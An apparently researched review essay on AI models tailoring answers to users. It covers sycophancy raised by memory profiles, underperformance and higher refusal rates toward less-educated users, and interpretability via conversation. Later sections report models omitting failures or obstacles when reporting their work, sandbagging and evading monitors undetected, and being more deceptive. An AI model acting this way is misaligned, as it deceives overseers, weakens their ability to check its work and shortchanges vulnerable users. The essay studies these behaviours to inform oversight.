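Even without such an experiment, a model's answers can depend on who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated than when they saw no biography. On science questions, GPT-4's drop was not significant. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It told one user that a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered such questions correctly for others.

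Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach models to give such people less accurate answers. They didn't test this explanation, and biased training text could also explain the result. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge may have been caricatures. The models tested are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models.

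By contrast, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of six models' advice on quitting smoking, found that self-described experts received fewer facts than self-described novices. The models may have omitted basic facts as unnecessary or condescending for an expert. But a lung specialist who secretly smokes may know that a drug for quitting exists without ever having looked into taking it. The expert and novice personas also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not have caused the gap. If it did, an overseer who mentions her qualifications to get a better explanation could get a less complete one.

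### Does knowing the user make models more agreeable?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the asker to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the asker had done anything wrong.

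Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the student had revealed about herself, raised the sycophancy rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, and neither the profile nor the full conversations had one on GPT 5.1. Personal context therefore doesn't always make a model more agreeable, although GPT 5.1 was already sycophantic in 41% of cases without it.

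Knowing the student accounted for only part of the rise. Unrelated conversations with no information about her also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' contents. Political explanations, by contrast, moved closer to a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, so a more accurate user model led to more mirroring.

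Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test on 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages in which particular fictional users invited agreement, and measured how often a model endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified. This measure excludes agreement with correct claims, which isn't sycophancy.

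| Context added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching user | +7.0 points |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.5 points |

Judging from the reported baselines, the matching profile raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement from roughly 22% to 29%. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of the wrong user had little effect. The matching profile raised the rate by about as much for high-stakes claims (7.0 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.9 points).

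Even without a profile, models inappropriately agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed very open to it. If this also happened in oversight, the overseers least inclined to question their own judgement would get the least help doing so. But the users were fictional and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so these rates don't show how often models inappropriately agree in ordinary use.

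It is less clear whether models tailor their agreement to the individual or simply become more agreeable when they have a profile. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of sycophantic responses were specific to particular profiles, meaning that at most a quarter of the personas triggered sycophancy on the same question. Most sycophantic responses occurred across most personas. This differs from the finding that the wrong profile had little effect, perhaps because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for one user. A general rise in agreeableness would also mislead overseers, but their experts might notice it.

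An AI could still flatter experts by repeating their own mistakes to them. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory that chatbots keep about users, includes cases in which the memory records a user's expertise along with a clearly wrong opinion. Models sometimes repeated the opinion to the user. If an AI had stored a radiologist's mistaken belief about a type of scan, it could use that belief to explain the next scan of that type, and she would probably take the explanation as confirmation.

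### Flattery that nobody asked for

If training on approval is the cause, people should prefer answers that agree with them, and they do, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that the preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in one collection but −2.3 in another, so it matters who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

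These figures weaken the simple claim that human ratings teach models to flatter. But they provide little evidence about hidden failures, because the raters could see all of each answer they compared. The researchers also didn't test what models learn when trained on these ratings.

The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on ratings from another AI. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded sycophancy anyway. For instance, the rules for social harmony favoured avoiding a contentious correction even when the user had her facts wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy with rules that emphasised the value and another with rules that favoured its opposite.

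After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was small, but it appeared in all 20 pairs and had grown from 0.3 points near the start of training. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The experiment still shows how a developer who asks only for supportive explanations could get flattering ones.

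### Side effect or deliberate concealment?

An AI may omit failures without planning to deceive anyone. In Lang and colleagues' model, training reinforces whatever the rater prefers, and the assistant doesn't need any idea of what the rater believes. They still call the result deceptive because it systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and this definition doesn't require intent. They distinguish it from a hypothetical AI that pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to act against them later.

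A model may omit information selectively without planning to. It could learn that short, cheerful reports earn high ratings when a profile mentions a junior job title, without representing the reason. Williams and colleagues compared the reasoning traces a trained model produced for the same user with and without signs of being easily influenced. When the model gave harmful advice, it almost always justified this in the trace as being for the user's own good, and quite often described manipulating her for that purpose. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent, because a trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

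What a developer should do next depends on why the model omits failures. If it learned to omit them because raters couldn't see the full record, showing raters that record removes the reward for omission. A model that was deliberately concealing failures might respond by concealing them only where it expected nobody to look.

An employer can test for selective omission without settling whether it is intentional. The employer could give the AI the same records of failed work many times, changing only whether the overseer's profile suggests an ability to check them, and count how often the AI's report omits the failure. If the AI omitted it in 20% of reports to one kind of overseer and 10% to the other, about 200 reports for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the experiments on language models described here ran this test. The audit of advice on quitting smoking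 came closest, because it counted the facts each persona received, but those were facts about quitting, not failures in the model's own work.

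## Explanation by a model that tracks what its overseer knows

An AI that can tell which overseers are unable to check its reports could earn more approval by leaving out its failures. It could instead do what a teacher does, and use what they don't know to decide what to explain next. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should do this when they explain themselves. The model would talk with the user while keeping a user model, an estimate of what she knows and wants. This is a position paper from Google DeepMind and reports no experiments.

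### Luck, verbosity and the user model

Agentic interpretability, as Kim and colleagues call it, has three components. The first is proactive assistance, in which the language model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the user to ask the right question. The second is multi-turn interaction, which lets understanding build up over a long dialogue. The third is that the language model and the user form mental models of each other. The language model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user learns to predict how the language model behaves. The language model's picture of the user can be an organised record, or simply its use of something the user said earlier, such as never having heard of gravitational waves.

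Without a model of the overseer, they argue, an AI has to either explain too much or guess what she doesn't know. Suppose an explanation relies on ten background facts and the overseer lacks two of them. An AI that doesn't know which two can explain all ten, which wastes most of her reading time, or pick two at random, with a 1 in 45 chance of choosing the right ones.

Definitions that an overseer can open would fill the gaps in her knowledge that she notices, so tracking what she knows would help most with the gaps she hasn't noticed. Those gaps are also the hardest for the model to detect, since she won't mention them.

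Kim and colleagues illustrate the idea with chess. Earlier researchers had taught grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It might question a player and find that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then name a new concept "super_chess_37", design puzzles around it and explain it in small steps while she asks questions. The aim is to keep her working on tasks she can do with guidance but not yet alone, a range the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development.

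Researchers could test whether a chess player has learned a concept by asking her to recognise it in new positions or by checking whether her rating improves. If she has learned something false, she will probably lose games and find out. An overseer may get no such feedback. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that language models have little insight into why they do some things well and others badly. A model could therefore give a false account of its own behaviour, tailored to what the overseer knows.

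### Building a user model from past explanations

Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues built an organised user model for robots that answer questions about their own behaviour (*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, 2025). The system stores a list of concepts each user has supposedly learned, such as "The robot cannot reach all objects on the table". Each concept has a date and an embedding, a list of numbers that software uses to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning. After every explanation, a language model lists what the user has learned from it and adds this to her record. A new concept that closely resembles an old one replaces it.

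When she asks another question, the system retrieves the stored concepts that seem relevant and estimates the probability that she remembers each one:

P = exp(−λt),

where t is the time since the concept's date and λ sets how fast people forget. The system weights these probabilities by how relevant the concepts are, then chooses one of four levels of detail, from a complete explanation to a single sentence.

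Gebellí and colleagues compared three ways of finding relevant concepts. The system could compare the record with the user's question, with the robot's log of what caused the event, or with a full explanation it had already written. In the third design, a second step shortens the explanation, but only if the system has found something relevant. The question alone is a poor guide to which concepts are relevant, because the answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" depends on whether the apple was out of reach or the robot never saw it.

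They tested the designs on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a robot that patrols a hospital ward looking for hazards such as fallen patients. Each simulated user asked about two topics, then returned a week or a month later to ask about one of them or a new one. The table shows the results after a week, with a medium threshold for how similar a concept had to be. Each design had 140 runs on familiar topics and 140 on new ones.

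| Compared with the record | Relevant concepts found | Explanation shortened, familiar topic | Explanation shortened, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Robot's log | 46% | 46% | 26% |
| Full explanation | 50% | 39% | 3% |

The last column matters most for an overseer. When a user asks about a new topic, the system can't safely leave anything out, because she doesn't know any of it yet. But when the system compared the record with her question, it still cut about a third of the explanation. When it used every stored concept without checking relevance, the designs without a second step cut explanations of new topics by 65%, which would shorten an explanation of average length from 509 characters to about 180.

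Comparing the record with the full explanation almost eliminated this error. The comparison also missed half of the relevant concepts, but a miss only means that the user hears something she already knows. With a looser threshold, even this design shortened explanations of new topics by 24%.

Gebellí and colleagues did not test the explanations with people. They measured how much shorter the explanations became, but not which facts were left out. They read a tenth of the explanations and found that these were truthful and addressed the root cause. An explanation could meet both standards and still omit a fact that a particular user needed. They plan a longer study of whether personalised explanations improve usability without reducing people's understanding.

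### A concept wrongly marked as known

In an illustration by Gebellí and colleagues, a user asks a robot why it mistook an orange for an apple. The robot answers that it sometimes confuses objects, especially in bad light or from an unusual angle. Some days later, it mistakes a lemon for a peach and explains that the reasons are the same as before. This sensibly saves the user time if she learned both reasons from the first answer.

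Suppose instead that a boiling kettle drowned out the end of that answer, so she heard about the light but not the angle. The update step uses only the robot's explanation, so her record lists both. The table shows the record's entry for the angle over time, with λ at 0.02 per day.

| Day | What the robot tells her | Recorded chance that she knows about angles | What she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
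| 0, before the answer | Nothing yet | Not in the record | Neither reason |
| 0, after the answer | Bad light and unusual angles | 100% | Bad light |
| 5 | "The same reasons as before" | 90% | Bad light |
| 35 | A longer explanation, perhaps | 50% | Bad light, until she hears it |

If the angle caused the mistake on day 5, she may turn on a lamp and wonder why the robot still gets the fruit wrong. She is unlikely to ask about another reason, because she remembers one and doesn't know there was a second. The forgetting curve would eventually correct the record by accident. But if the update step lists the concept again after the short answer, the concept's date changes to day 5 and the correction is delayed, and regular short answers could delay it indefinitely.

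The underlying error is to treat everything the robot has explained as something she has learned. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that a future version could store an initial probability that the user knows a concept. If u is that probability,

P = u × exp(−λt).

With u at 0.5, the recorded chance on day 5 would be 45% instead of 90%, and the robot would probably give a fuller answer. Before marking a concept as known, the system could also ask her a question, such as what she would check if the robot misidentified a fruit in good light. Gebellí and colleagues consider frequent questions impractical because they interrupt people, but an employer could reserve them for facts that would change an overseer's decision, such as when the hospital robot is likely to overlook a fallen patient.

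### Reading the user model a chatbot already has

Some chatbots form a model of the user without being designed to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found one inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could also change the chatbot's estimate by pushing its internal activity in the direction that a probe associates with, say, a wealthier user, and then see what happened to its answers.

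Answers to a question about travelling to Hawaii gave different flight options depending on the user's assumed status. Changing the assumed education or status could also make answers shorter. Nobody requested this tailoring, and users could easily miss it because they see only one version of each answer.

TalkTuner, a dashboard by Chen and colleagues, displays the four estimates beside the conversation and lets the user correct them. In a test with 19 people, the estimates were right 78% of the time on average after six turns, though less often for women. The estimates can also change on very little evidence. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard (2025), a greeting like "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult.

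A similar dashboard for overseers would need to show what the system assumes they know, because demographic traits don't reveal this. A radiologist could correct a false entry such as "familiar with slice thickness", but only if she recognised that it was false. The kitchen user, who remembered a good reason for the robot's errors, might well have left her record unchanged.

A small follow-up, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, used probes on another Meta model, Llama-3.2 3B, to see how quickly its estimate of the user's age changed when a different user took over. The estimate changed immediately if the conversation mentioned the switch, and usually within about one turn if it didn't. That is reassuring for overseers who hand over a shared screen at the end of a shift. But a stored record of concepts would still describe the previous overseer until the system identified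 the new one.

### What a conversation can miss

Kim and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' work as evidence that a user model can affect a language model's behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways. They also concede that an interactive explanation may be less complete than one from what they call inspective interpretability, the direct examination of a model's internals. Some researchers in that field try to identify every internal mechanism behind a behaviour, precisely enough to detect deception reliably. A conversation covers only what the user and the model bring up, and a deceptive model would avoid the topics that mattered most. Kim and colleagues therefore think direct inspection may be better for high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models, such as auditing a model for hidden goals.

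They still see a use for conversation in such cases. In what they call "open-model surgery", researchers would talk to a model while disabling some of its internal connections or amplifying some of its activity, and ask it to explain the effects. They compare this to surgeons talking with a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A model that wanted to deceive the researchers would have to fit its story to changes they could observe for themselves.

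A contradiction would be weaker evidence of deception than this comparison suggests, because an honest model that can't accurately describe its own workings would also contradict the evidence. Suppose one model in 100 is deceptive, and the method finds contradictions in 60% of deceptive models and 30% of honest ones. After finding a contradiction, researchers should raise the probability of deception from 1% to only about 2%. The contradiction would still show that the model's explanations are unreliable, but researchers would need other evidence to find out why. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer responsible for many hospitals might have but a radiologist checking one scan wouldn't.

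Kim and colleagues add that long questioning could expose a deceptive model even without surgery, because the model would have to keep its story consistent throughout. How hard that is depends on the model's ability, and models' abilities have changed since they wrote.

### Different conversations and a common record

An importance chart looks the same to everyone who reads it, so colleagues can point to the same bar and argue about it. They have no such shared record when each talks to the AI separately. Suppose two radiologists each discuss the same head scan with an AI. It mentions the scan's thick slices to the first but not to the second, because it has a record that the second already knows about them. If the two then disagree about whether to order another scan, neither has any reason to suspect that the AI told them different things. Someone investigating a missed bleed would have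 to read both conversations and notice what one left out.

Repeating the conversation might not help the investigator either, since small changes in wording can produce substantially different answers. Kim and colleagues expect conversations to vary widely even among experts who attended the same school and work on the same project. They acknowledge the lack of a shared document as an objection to their proposal, and reply that the model could write a summary report at the end. People could check their understanding against the report, as they would with the minutes of a meeting, and ask the model to improve it.

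A summary of an overseer's conversation with the model would have the same gaps as the conversation. A system that writes only a tailored explanation provides no full version to check for those gaps, but the most accurate design in Gebellí and colleagues' tests writes the full explanation before it consults the user's record. An employer could save that full explanation as the common record and compare each overseer's conversation with it to list what the overseer hadn't heard.

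Saving the full version guards against mistakes in the user model, but it doesn't help if the AI leaves its own failures out of every version. To detect those omissions, someone would have to compare the report with a separate log of what the AI did.

### Are the models still cooperative?

In June 2025, Kim and colleagues judged that most advanced language models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception. They called this period a crucial window for developing conversational methods. Reports from late 2026 are more mixed.

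OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's checks raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

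OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than how it usually behaves. They still weaken the argument that long questioning would expose a deceptive model, because a model that can keep incriminating details out of its reasoning may also be able to keep them out of an explanation. OpenAI concludes that auditing requires methods beyond reading the reasoning trace, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' preference for direct inspection in high-stakes work.

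OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, after internal tests. According to a Reuters story in CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

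OpenAI did release the versions that followed, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to their safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both are similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Nothing in these reports indicates that the omissions depended on who was reading. But a developer who gave such a system a detailed user model would be relying on it to decide what to leave out for each overseer, when it already omits things that overseers need.

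### Questions about human raters

Researchers can test whether people judge a model better after questioning it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the questions of whether querying a stronger model helps people tell its accurate answers from its inaccurate ones, and which queries work best. Agentic interpretability would be one way to run such a conversation, with the model volunteering information as well as answering questions.

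AISI's agenda also includes questions about the people whose ratings train AI systems. AISI asks whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident ratings, pool several people's ratings, or let raters discuss their views first. It also asks whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth getting fewer ratings, and whether raters ignore AI assistants or follow them uncritically. When one copy of a model criticises another's argument, AISI wants to know whether raters can tell which copy is right. It also asks whether non-experts can tell from the tone or crispness of an AI's answer how trustworthy it is, as they sometimes can with human experts. Finally, it notes that auditors looking for suspicious behaviour can find it hard to stay attentive when almost everything they see is fine, and to review unfamiliar code.

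AISI addresses individual differences by suggesting that less weight be given to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It doesn't ask whether a different explanation would have made them better judges, and tailored explanations are not among the listed problems.
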